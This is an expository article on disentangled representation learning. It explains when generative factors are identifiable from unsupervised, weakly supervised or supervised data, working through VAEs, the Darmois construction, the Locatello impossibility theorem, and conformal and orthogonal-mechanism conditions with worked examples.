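# Can unsupervised, weakly supervised and fully supervised learners recover generative factors?

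## Generative factors, what it means to recover them, and the kinds of supervision

Disentangled representation learning is the part of machine learning that tries to recover, from observations (usually images), the few underlying quantities that produced them. For example, each picture in a collection might show one square on a plain background, with only the square's size, colour and horizontal position varying between pictures. A picture of 64 by 64 pixels holds thousands of numbers, but three numbers, one each for size, colour and position, are enough to redraw any of them. These three quantities are the generative factors (papers also call them factors of variation, sources, latents or concepts). The field's central question is how much help a program needs to find them from the pixels.

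The usual model of such data represents size, colour and position as $z = (z_1, z_2, z_3)$. A value of $z$ is drawn from a probability distribution $p(z)$, and a fixed function $g$, the mixing function, turns it into an image $x = g(z)$. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) describes the common version, in which the factors are independent, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$ and a small square is as likely to be red as a large one. Theorems often also assume that $g$ is invertible, meaning that different factor values always give different images. A white square on a white background would break that assumption, because the image is the same whatever the square's size and position.

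An encoder is a function $r$, in practice a neural network, that takes an image $x$ and returns a short vector of numbers, the representation $r(x)$. The representation is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate or group of coordinates, so that changing one factor while holding the others fixed changes only that coordinate or group. Suppose the image shows a square, and the factors are its size, colour (a number for the hue) and position. If $r(x)$ = (size, colour, position), enlarging the square changes only the first coordinate. If $r(x)$ = (size + colour, size − colour, position), enlarging the square changes the first two coordinates, so the representation is entangled. No information is lost, since half the sum of those two coordinates is the size and half their difference is the colour, but no single coordinate represents size alone.

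Independent coordinates are not necessarily disentangled. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) make this point in *β-VAE* with the example of principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated directions in data that do not in general line up with the factors. Similarly, if the square's size and colour are independent and follow the same bell curve, then size + colour and size − colour are also independent of each other, although each mixes the two factors. This is a simple case of a general theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019), which states that single unlabelled images are not enough to determine the factors without further assumptions.

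### Identifiability and its grades

Before asking whether a network finds the factors, we need to ask whether the data determine them. Suppose two models, one with $p$ and $g$ and the other with $p'$ and $g'$, satisfy the stated assumptions and produce images with exactly the same distribution. Then we cannot distinguish the models from their images, however many we have. The factors are identifiable up to a class of harmless changes if the factor vectors of any two such models differ only by a change from that class.

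Identifiability assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so a real training run can still fail to recover an identifiable factor. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem assumes infinite data and a known number of changing factors, while their algorithm uses a finite data set, an approximate fit and a guess at that number.

Theorems differ in what they count as harmless. The strictest standard is coordinate-wise recovery, where each of the learner's coordinates corresponds to one true factor, though the learner may list colour before size and measure size in its own units. Some theorems of this kind allow a coordinate to be changed only by multiplying it by a constant. *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* (2023) proves this for data with several related tasks. Others allow any invertible stretching of a single coordinate,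 such as using a square's area in place of its side length. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves a result of this kind.

Recovery up to a linear map is weaker. Here the learned vector equals the true one multiplied by some unknown invertible matrix, which is what happened with size + colour and size − colour. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020), on time series that switch between hidden states, gets this far when the components are Gaussian. (ICA is independent component analysis, the older statistical problem of unmixing independent signals.) The two grades can sit close together. The main result of *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) has, in its simplest form, the shape

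$$T^*(z^*) = A\,T(z),$$

where the starred quantities belong to the true model, $T$ and $T^*$ apply a separate function to each coordinate of the factor vector, and $A$ is an unknown invertible matrix. If one excludes distributions in which, roughly, only the mean shifts, $A$ often shrinks to a mere reordering, and the linear guarantee becomes a coordinate-wise one.

The weakest form of recovery is up to an arbitrary invertible map. For example, the representation (size + colour³, colour, position) can be inverted to get the factors back, but not with a matrix. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) includes a result of this strength. Such a guarantee can be worth very little for noiseless images, because if $g$ is invertible, the raw pixels are already an invertible function of the factors. It is more informative when the observations are noisy, or when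 it applies to a block of factors separately from the rest, such as size and colour together without position. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) sets out how these notions nest. Block recovery with one factor per block is the same as coordinate-wise recovery.

*Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) argues that going from linear to coordinate-wise recovery is often not worth the effort. If the factors occupy directions at right angles to one another, anyone who has labels for them can rotate the representation until each factor lines up with a coordinate. The paper's experiments partly support this. Random forests, which split on one coordinate at a time, did better on most data sets when the factors lined up with coordinates. Logistic regression weighs all coordinates at once, and its accuracy was more reliably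 related to whether the factors were at right angles than to whether they lined up with coordinates. However, linear recovery allows an arbitrary matrix, which need not preserve right angles. The argument also requires labels, so it doesn't help someone without them who wants to read a factor such as size off a single coordinate.

### The variational autoencoder and its β version

Most of the experiments on unlabelled images use some form of variational autoencoder, or VAE, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. It consists of two networks trained together. The encoder does not return a single vector for an image. It returns a distribution $q_\phi(z|x)$ over possible codes, normally a separate mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each coordinate. The decoder $p_\theta(x|z)$ goes the other way, from a code to a distribution over images.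 A third ingredient, the prior $p(z)$, is fixed in advance, typically as independent bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises, on average over the images,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

The expectation is the reconstruction term. Encode a picture of a square, draw a random code from the resulting distribution, decode it, and ask how probable the original picture is under the decoder's output. A code that puts the square in the wrong place scores badly. The subtracted term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. For Gaussian codes it is a sum over coordinates of

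$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2).$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image incurs no penalty, but it carries no information. A coordinate that encodes the square's position with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3. Because the objective penalizes precision, training makes coordinates precise where that improves the reconstruction most. The total $\mathcal{L}$ is a lower bound on $\log p_\theta(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model. The gap is exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given the image, which is usually too hard to compute.

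The β-VAE of Higgins and colleagues changes one thing, the price:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}[\log p_\theta(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)).$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE; with $\beta = 4$ the precise position coordinate adds about 9.2 to the penalty. Higgins and colleagues derive the formula by maximising reconstruction under a cap on the divergence, with β as the multiplier that enforces the cap. They expect disentangled codes because of an unproven hypothesis. If independent factors generated the data, the adequate code with the lowest penalty under an independent prior should give each factor its own coordinate.

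Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, split the KL term, averaged over the data, into the mutual information between image and code plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. Raising β therefore reduces the information the code carries about the image as well as the dependence between coordinates. As information is lost, reconstructions blur, and factors that alter few pixels can drop out of the code. Later variants such as FactorVAE and β-TCVAE add a penalty on the dependence alone. Higgins and colleagues found that both too small and too large a β gave entangled codes. On their own images of simple shapes, with $\beta = 4$, rotation ended up in two coordinates that resembled a sine and a cosine. This is a reasonable way to encode an angle, so there is good reason for definitions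 to allow a group of coordinates per factor.

### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner more likely to reach one solution than another. The value of β is an example. Two encoders might reconstruct the squares equally well, one with separate coordinates for size and colour and the other with a blend, and the penalty β places on the code can make training more likely to produce one of them. A restriction on the mixing function is also an inductive bias. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* relies on a penalty that favours a sparse Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives that records how each output of a function responds to each input). Among the solutions that fit the data, this penalty favours those with few dependencies between inputs and outputs.

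Less deliberate choices, such as the number of coordinates in the code and the type of network, also bias the result. To compare penalties fairly, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues gave every method in their 2020 experiments the same convolutional network and the same number of coordinates, ten. A bias helps only if it suits the data, so a preference for sparse dependencies doesn't help if the true factors all interact with one another.

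### What the learner receives

An unsupervised learner gets only unordered, unlabeled pictures of squares. Anything else it needs to recover the generative factors must come from its inductive bias.

Weak supervision gives the learner indirect information about the factors, for example a pair of images in which colour stays the same while size and position change. In the pair model of Locatello, Poole and colleagues, a vector $z$ produces one image, and a second vector, with some entries of $z$ redrawn at random, produces the other. The learner sees both images but isn't told which entries changed. Such pairs are easy to collect from video, because two nearby frames of a moving robot arm share most of their content. Reed, Zhang and colleagues (2015) had earlier used a more informative signal in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making*. They trained on triples of images with on–off switches that marked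 which parts of the code to take from the first image and which from the second in order to rebuild the third. Because the switches specify which factors match, they are closer to labels than an image pair alone.

Other weak signals are a ranking (this square is larger than that one, with neither size given), the time order of frames, or an auxiliary variable. If two machines printed the pictures and one printed large squares more often, a record of which machine printed each picture would be an auxiliary variable.

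A semi-supervised learner might have ten thousand pictures of squares, with size, colour and position written down for a hundred of them. The border with the unsupervised regime is not sharp. Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing β with a small set of labelled images or, failing that, by looking at what each coordinate does to the pictures. Either way, somebody who already knows the factors picks the model, so only the training is unsupervised.

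"Fully supervised" can mean that the learner is given factor labels or task labels. Factor labels give the size, colour and position for every picture, so recovery becomes an ordinary prediction problem. Task labels give each picture a class, such as whether the square would fit through a given slot, and a network can predict that class perfectly while discarding colour and position. A collection of tasks that depend on different factors can constrain the representation much more, and *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations* exploits this.

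### The benchmark data sets

Measuring recovery requires images whose true factors are on record, so researchers rely on a small group of artificial or tightly controlled collections.

- **dSprites**, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, released, has 737,280 black-and-white images of a flat shape that varies in shape (square, ellipse or heart), scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.
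- **Shapes3D**, from Burgess and Kim (2018), in *3D Shapes Dataset*, has 480,000 rendered images of an object in a room, with floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation as its factors.
- **Cars3D** consists of 17,568 renderings from the car models that Reed and colleagues used, and its factors are the car model (183 of them), the rotation angle (24) and the camera elevation (4).
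- **SmallNORB**, by Huang and LeCun (2005), in *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, has photographs of 50 toys in five categories under varying elevation, azimuth (the horizontal viewing angle) and lighting.
- **MPI3D**, which *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced, shows an object on a robot arm in 1,036,800 real photographs and two simulated versions of the same size, and its factors are object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour and the arm's two angles of movement.

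SmallNORB stores the labels for the two meanings of full supervision in separate files. One file holds the category of each toy, such as truck or animal, and the other holds the individual toy, elevation, azimuth and lighting.

MPI3D is the usual dataset for testing whether results hold on real photographs, and it also tests the assumption that $g$ is invertible. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) reports that a network trained directly on the factor labels, using real photographs at 64 by 64 pixels, could consistently infer only five of the seven factors. Object shape and size remained somewhat ambiguous even in the unaltered images. A learner may therefore do poorly on those two factors because of the images rather than its training method.

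All five collections contain every combination of their factor values, so the factors are independent by construction. Factors in ordinary photographs are seldom independent; for example, cows tend to appear on grass.

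## The proof that unlabelled data alone do not determine the factors

### Linear mixing

The benchmark collections have independent factors by construction, which should make recovery as easy as possible. Whether unlabelled observations then determine the factors depends on which mixing functions we allow. Statisticians first settled the linear case, in which $x = Az$ for an unknown invertible matrix $A$. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, illustrates this case with two loudspeakers playing different pieces of music in one room while two microphones each record a weighted sum of them. Recovering the separate pieces without knowing the weights or the music is a linear independent component analysis (linear ICA) problem.

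The task can be solved if the factors are independent, none of them is constant, and at most one follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Forré proves that any two linear descriptions of the recordings that meet these conditions have the same factors up to order, scale and a constant shift, which is coordinate-wise recovery. Comon published this result in 1994.

The exception for Gaussian factors is not just a gap in the proof, as size + colour and size − colour have already shown. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussians is

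$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotating the plane by any angle leaves this density as it was, so the rotated coordinates are again independent standard Gaussians. A change in $A$ can undo the rotation, and the observations stay the same.

With any other distribution, the rotation leaves a trace. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, give a short proof, which for two factors comes down to one equation. First rescale the observations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one. Apart from a possible reflection, only a rotation then remains unknown. Suppose a learner's candidate coordinates $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the true factors turned by an angle $\theta$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent, the logarithm of their joint density is a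 function of $y_1$ plus a function of $y_2$, so its mixed second derivative must be zero. That derivative works out as

$$\frac{\partial^2 \log p(y)}{\partial y_1 \partial y_2} = \sin\theta \cos\theta \,\big[\ell_1''(z_1) - \ell_2''(z_2)\big],$$

where $\ell_i$ is the log-density of factor $i$. For standard Gaussians both second derivatives equal −1 everywhere, so the bracket vanishes and every angle passes. No other distribution has a log-density with a constant second derivative. If even one of the two factors is non-Gaussian, the bracket is therefore non-zero somewhere, and the only angles that pass are multiples of 90 degrees, which just swap the factors or flip their signs. This version of the proof needs finite variances and smooth densities; Forré's doesn't.

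The same fact has an older and more general form, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. As *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains, two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian. So size + colour and size − colour can be independent only if size and colour are both Gaussian.

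A learner can turn this into a search. Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of a standardised variable, minus 3, and it is zero for a Gaussian. Forré shows that for independent factors with variance one and weights whose squares sum to one,

$$\mathrm{kurt}\Big(\sum_j w_j z_j\Big) = \sum_j w_j^4\, \mathrm{kurt}(z_j).$$

A uniform factor has excess kurtosis −1.2. An equal mixture of two uniform factors gives each a weight of about 0.71, whose fourth power is 0.25, so the mixture's excess kurtosis is −0.6. The learner can try many directions and keep those where excess kurtosis is furthest from zero. If all the factors are Gaussian, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, so this search cannot find them. Kurtosis is only a proxy for non-Gaussianity. A factor that takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 is not Gaussian but also has zero excess kurtosis. The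 search would miss it, although the identifiability theorem still covers it.

### Nonlinear mixing and the Darmois construction

Images are not linear mixtures of their factors, since moving a square to the right does not add a fixed pattern to the pixels. The next question is whether independence, perhaps together with non-Gaussianity, still determines the factors when the mixing function can be any smooth invertible function.

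Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and showed how to construct families of them. Later work usually cites their 1999 journal paper. Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, summarises that paper as showing that the solution is "highly non-unique if the data has no temporal structure", and adds that it also restores identifiability by strongly restricting the nonlinearity.

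The simplest way to build a false solution goes back to the statistician Darmois in 1952. Given two observed quantities $x_1$ and $x_2$, define

$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

Here $y_1$ is the percentile of $x_1$ among all observations, written as a number between 0 and 1, and $y_2$ is the percentile of $x_2$ among observations with the same $x_1$. Percentiles of a continuous quantity are uniformly distributed, so $y_2$ is uniform whatever the value of $x_1$. Knowing $x_1$ therefore does not help predict $y_2$, and since $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are independent.

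To see what goes wrong, let size and colour be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose an instrument reports $x_1$ = size + colour and $x_2$ = colour. As long as the sum is below 1, the construction gives

$$y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{size} + \text{colour})^2, \qquad y_2 = \frac{\text{colour}}{\text{size} + \text{colour}}.$$

A square with size 0.2 and colour 0.6 gets the coordinates (0.32, 0.75). If its size increases to 0.3 and its colour stays the same, the coordinates become about (0.41, 0.67). Changing only the size changes both coordinates, so they are entangled even though they are independent. If the construction starts from $x_2$ instead, the first coordinate is the colour, and the second, the percentile of size + colour among squares of that colour, is exactly the size. Both orders produce independent coordinates, so we cannot use independence to determine which order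 recovers the true factors.

The mixture in this example is linear and its factors are uniform, so linear ICA would recover them. The data no longer determine the factors once the learner's model allows nonlinear mixing functions, even if the true function is linear.

With more observed quantities, the recipe continues in the same way, and each new coordinate is a percentile conditional on all the earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) describes Hyvärinen and Pajunen's version as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which removes from each new vector its overlap with the previous ones. Their version removes all statistical dependence, not just overlap.

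There are many more false solutions than orderings of the variables. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that one can first replace $x_1$ by almost any function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ and then apply the same recipe, so almost any function of the data can pass for an independent component. Knowing the distribution of the true factors does not help, because one can stretch a uniform coordinate until it has the same distribution as a true factor, Gaussian or not, without making it depend on the other coordinates. This is why assuming non-Gaussian factors, which makes them recoverable in the linear case, does not make them recoverable in the nonlinear case.

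### Theorem 1 and its proof

Locatello and colleagues brought this line of argument into research on disentanglement with their 2019 theorem. Let $z$ be a vector of $d > 1$ factors with a density of the form $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ from the set of possible factor values (the support of $z$) onto itself such that

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and almost every } u,$$

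$$P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \quad \text{for every } u \text{ in the support.}$$

The first condition means that every new coordinate depends on every old one, which Locatello and colleagues call complete entanglement. The second means that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$.

Suppose the images come from a mixing function $g$ applied to $z$. Let $\hat z = f(z)$ and $\hat g(\hat z) = g(f^{-1}(\hat z))$. This second model undoes $f$ and then applies $g$, so it produces the same images with the same probabilities. A representation that is disentangled with respect to $z$ must be entangled with respect to $\hat z$, and a learner cannot tell from the images alone which model produced them.

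The proof builds $f$ in four steps. $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution function of factor $i$, which turns a value into its percentile, and $\Phi$ is that of a standard Gaussian.

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, $F_i(z_i)$. The results are independent and uniform.
2. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to each percentile. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply the vector by an orthogonal matrix $Q$ (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians, for the reason given above.
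4. Undo the first two steps, with $\Phi$ and then $F_i^{-1}$ on each coordinate. Each coordinate gets back the distribution it started with.

The full map is $f = F^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ Q \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ F$. Every step except $Q$ acts on each coordinate separately, so by the chain rule $\partial f_i / \partial u_j$ is the matrix entry $Q_{ij}$ multiplied by non-zero numbers. Since $Q_{ij}$ is non-zero, the derivative is too.

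The remaining step is to find infinitely many such matrices. Locatello and colleagues take $Q = I - 2vv^{\top}$, where $v$ is a unit vector with first entry $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and every other entry $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$. Each $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 gives a different matrix. With three factors and $\alpha = 1/3$, $Q$ has 1/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 everywhere else. It sends (1, 0, 0) to about (0.33, −0.67, −0.67), so a change in size alone changes all three coordinates.

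Two factors and an ordinary rotation by 45 degrees make the arithmetic easier. If size and colour are standard Gaussians, only the third step does anything, and it sends (1, 0) to about (0.71, 0.71). If they are uniform between 0 and 1, we need all the steps, because rotating directly would turn the square of possible values into a diamond, which anyone could tell apart from the original. The detour through the Gaussian avoids this:

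| True size and colour | As Gaussian values | After rotation | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (0.99, 0) | (0.70, 0.70) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.98, 0.50) | (2.05, 0) | (1.45, 1.45) | (0.93, 0.93) |
| (0.84, 0.84) | (0.99, 0.99) | (0, 1.41) | (0.50, 0.92) |

Only the size changes from the first row to the second, but both new coordinates rise. Only the colour changes from the first row to the third, but one new coordinate falls and the other rises. Yet the new coordinates are independent and uniform over the whole collection of squares, just as size and colour are.

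A penalty on dependence, such as the one in FactorVAE, cannot by itself favour $z$ over $f(z)$, because the coordinates of $f(z)$ are as independent as those of $z$. The Gaussian prior usually used in a variational autoencoder doesn't help either. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that it adds the rotation problem of the linear case to the nonlinear one. A decoder whose first layer multiplies the code by a matrix can absorb a rotation into its weights, so a network of the same size can generate the same images from the rotated code.

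More unlabelled data would not help to determine the factors. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with supervised learning, where even a simple method such as nearest-neighbour classification converges to the right answer as the number of labelled examples grows.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem is about arbitrary generative models. A source whose factors are $z$ and a source whose factors are $f(z)$ produce images with the same distribution, so a method given only the images has no basis for returning different representations for the two sources. A representation that is right for one source is wrong for the other, so no unsupervised method works for every source. A method can still work on particular sources. For example, one with a built-in tendency to find size and colour would do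 well on every collection of images made from size and colour.

We also can't infer a failure rate from the theorem. Size and colour have infinitely many entangled alternatives, but that doesn't show how often a real process uses one of them. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real generative models may have structure that a suitable bias could exploit, and that the theorem does not account for such structure.

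There is no mathematical reason to treat $z$ as the natural description and $f(z)$ as the contrived one. If the second source were the real one, the blends would be its factors, and size and colour would be the entangled coordinates. We prefer size and colour because of knowledge from outside the distribution of images, for example that someone can repaint a square without resizing it.

The assumption that the factors are independent matters less than it might seem. Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for factorised priors, though they expected something similar to hold for others. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, observe that the Darmois construction produces independent coordinates even from dependent factors, and conclude that for independently drawn observations no fixed prior is enough for identifiability,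 whether it factorises or not. If large squares tend to be red, we can first convert size and colour into independent percentiles with the Darmois construction, then rotate by way of the Gaussian, and finally undo the conversion. The new pair has the same joint distribution as the old one, including the correlation. (Whether every new coordinate then depends on every old one needs a separate check.)

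The assumption that the factors have a density matters more for interpreting the experiments. A factor with only a few possible values, such as shape in dSprites, has no density. Its percentiles jump, so the first step of the proof fails. In *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, Locatello (2021) lists the small number of independent, discrete factors in all the data sets as a limitation of the experiments. Strictly speaking, Theorem 1 therefore does not apply to the benchmarks.

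A similar problem does arise with discrete factors, and simple arithmetic is enough to show it. Suppose there are three sizes and three colours, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and all nine combinations are equally common. Define two new factors as the remainders of size + colour and of size + 2 × colour after division by 3. Each of the nine combinations gets its own pair of new values, so the new factors are also independent and uniform, and any change in size alone or colour alone changes both. (With only two sizes and two colours, complete entanglement of this kind is impossible, although partial entanglement is not.)

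But these relabellings scramble the order of the sizes, so neighbouring values of a new factor can correspond to very different pictures. A learner biased towards smooth decoders would therefore be somewhat less likely to choose them. That bias helps much less with continuous factors, because $f$ is itself smooth whenever the densities are smooth and positive. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how badly a particular network will do on dSprites. The same paper studies that question experimentally, using more than 12,000 trained models.

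### Why the bias must suit both the model and the data

Locatello and colleagues conclude that unsupervised disentanglement requires inductive biases on both the models and the data sets. The learner needs a bias to choose between solutions that fit equally well, and whether that bias leads to the right one depends on how the data were generated.

Suppose a learner always picks the solution with the simplest decoder, by some fixed measure of simplicity. If pictures are simpler to draw from size and colour than from any blend of the two, it will find size and colour. If some other process produces pictures that are simplest to draw from a blend, the same learner will consistently return that blend, which might make it look more reliable than it is. Conversely, helpful structure in the data does not help a learner that ignores it.

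Gresele and colleagues combine both requirements by defining identifiability relative to a set of allowed pairs of a mixing function and a factor distribution. The learner must search within that set, and the true process must belong to it. Theorem 1 shows that the set of all smooth invertible mixing functions with independent factors is too large for the factors to be identifiable. It doesn't show how much smaller the set must be, but some restrictions on the mixing function are known to be enough.

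### How much of this was new

Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) could fairly say they had known this for decades. Hyvärinen and colleagues attribute the impossibility of nonlinear ICA to Darmois's construction of 1952, describe Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 result as a slight generalisation of it, and call the theorem of Locatello and colleagues "a slight variation". *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) credits earlier work with both general ways of building false solutions, the Darmois construction and functions that rearrange the factor values without changing their distribution. The $f$ of Theorem 1 is of the second type. Locatello and colleagues cite the 1999 paper and write that their result may not surprise readers who know the ICA literature.

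Locatello's thesis explains what Theorem 1 adds to the older result. The older result is about functions that turn noiseless observations into independent components, with as many components as observed quantities. Theorem 1 is about the factors themselves, so the observation can be noisy and can have thousands of pixels even if there are only three factors. It also guarantees complete entanglement, unlike the Darmois construction, which returned colour and size exactly for one of the two orders in the example above.

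The reply is still right that the older work had already established the central point.

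## Assumptions under which unlabelled data are enough

The theorems that guarantee recovery from single unlabelled observations restrict the mixing function, the distribution of the factors, or both. Most proofs compare two models that fit the images equally well, with mixing functions $g$ and $g'$. They study the map $h = g^{-1} \circ g'$, which converts the second model's factor values into the first model's. Recovery is coordinate-wise if the assumptions allow $h$ only to reorder the coordinates and stretch each one separately.

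We can see how strict each assumption is by applying it to a simple picture of one square on a black background. The factors are the square's horizontal position, size (the side length, with the centre fixed) and colour. The edge pixels shade smoothly as the square moves or grows.

### Preserving lengths, angles or volumes

A local isometry preserves lengths, so a small step in factor space changes the image by an amount equal to the length of the step, wherever the step starts and whatever its direction. If $g$ and $g'$ both have this property, so does $h$, and the only such maps from Euclidean space to itself are rotations and reflections combined with a shift. That leaves a linear ICA problem, in which the factors are identifiable up to order, sign and a shift if at most one of them is Gaussian. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* credits this result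 to Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021). The square does not meet the assumption, because moving a large square by one pixel changes the image more than moving a small one, which has shorter edges.

Conformal maps preserve angles but can magnify by different amounts in different places. Their Jacobian has the form $J_g(z) = \lambda(z)\,O(z)$, where $\lambda(z)$ is a number and the columns of $O(z)$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. The same paper proves that with three or more factors, at most one of them Gaussian, and a mild smoothness condition on their densities, conformal mixing is identifiable up to order, sign, a shift and one scale shared by all coordinates. The proof relies on Liouville's theorem that, in three or more dimensions, the only conformal maps from ordinary space to itself are combinations of rotations, reflections, shifts, scalings and inversions, which turn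 space inside out around a point. Two dimensions allow many more conformal maps, and there the proof also requires each factor to have a bounded range and a density bounded above and away from zero. The result extends to maps that first stretch each factor and then act conformally, in which case the factors are recovered up to such stretching.

When the square moves or grows slightly, the squared change in the image is proportional to the side length, so position and size are a conformal pair in suitable units. Recolouring the square produces a squared change proportional to its area, so no choice of units makes all three factors conformal together.

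Preserving volume is not enough to recover the factors. A volume-preserving map can rotate each point around a centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, which mixes the coordinates but leaves a uniform distribution uniform. The paper proves that similar false solutions exist for any sufficiently smooth factor density, even when the learner is given that density. With three factors, volume preservation puts one constraint on the Jacobian at each point, while conformality puts five.

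### Effects at right angles

Gresele and colleagues proposed a condition between these extremes, which they call independent mechanism analysis. It requires the effects of different factors on the observation to be at right angles:

$$\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \neq j \text{ and all } z.$$

Unlike in the conformal case, the columns can have different lengths. The motivation is that nature should not tune one factor's effect to another's, and two directions picked at random in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. To turn the condition into a training penalty, Gresele and colleagues compare two volumes. The columns of the Jacobian span a slanted box, whose volume is the absolute value of the determinant. An upright box with the same side lengths has a volume equal to their product. The penalty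 is the difference between the logarithms,

$$\sum_i \log \left\| \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i} \right\| - \log |\det J_g|,$$

which is zero only if the columns are orthogonal. Reordering the factors or stretching them one at a time does not change it.

The square's position and size satisfy the condition. Enlarging the square brightens pixels on both its left and right edges, while moving it right darkens the left edge and brightens the right, so the products of these changes cancel, apart from small effects at the corners. For colour, whether the condition holds depends on which property varies. Hue satisfies it if changing the hue keeps the sum of the squared colour channels constant, but brightness does not, because increasing either brightness or size brightens the edge pixels.

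Gresele and colleagues proved that the penalty is positive for every Darmois solution if some of the observed quantities depend on each other. If the true mixing function is conformal, the penalty is also positive for the rotated-Gaussian construction used in Theorem 1, except for special rotations such as those that only swap non-Gaussian factors. In experiments with 1,000 random conformal mixtures of two factors, every learned Darmois solution had a clearly positive penalty. These results do not prove full identifiability, because other false solutions might satisfy the condition.

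### Cartesian or polar coordinates

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, illustrate the remaining ambiguity with the position of a ball on a field. We can describe the position by Cartesian coordinates $(x, y)$ or by its distance and direction from the centre, $(r, \theta)$. The Cartesian coordinates are the observation itself, so their Jacobian is the identity matrix and its columns are orthogonal. In the polar case $x = r\cos\theta$ and $y = r\sin\theta$, and the columns are

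$$\frac{\partial (x,y)}{\partial r} = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta), \qquad \frac{\partial (x,y)}{\partial \theta} = (-r\sin\theta, r\cos\theta).$$

Their product is $-r\cos\theta\sin\theta + r\sin\theta\cos\theta = 0$. Orthogonality therefore gives no reason to prefer either description. If we also require independent factors, the answer depends on where the ball tends to be:

| Ball positions | Is the Cartesian pair independent? | Is the polar pair independent? |
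|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a square | Yes | No |
| Uniform on a disc | No | Yes |
| Round Gaussian cloud | Yes | Yes |

On a square with sides of length 2, the distance from the centre can reach 1.41 towards a corner but only 1 towards the middle of a side, so distance and direction are dependent. On a disc of radius 1, $y$ can be anywhere between −1 and 1 when $x = 0$, but only between about −0.44 and 0.44 when $x = 0.9$, so $x$ and $y$ are dependent. The polar density on the disc is $r/\pi = 2r \times 1/(2\pi)$, a function of distance times a constant for direction, so distance and direction are independent. For the Gaussian cloud, requiring both orthogonality and independence still doesn't rule out either Cartesian or polar coordinates.

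The extra assumption determines which factors the learner recovers, and these can be the wrong ones. Suppose a machine places the ball on a round field by sliding it along two perpendicular rails, spreading the positions evenly over the field. The machine controls $x$ and $y$, but a learner that assumes orthogonality and independence would select distance from the centre and direction instead.

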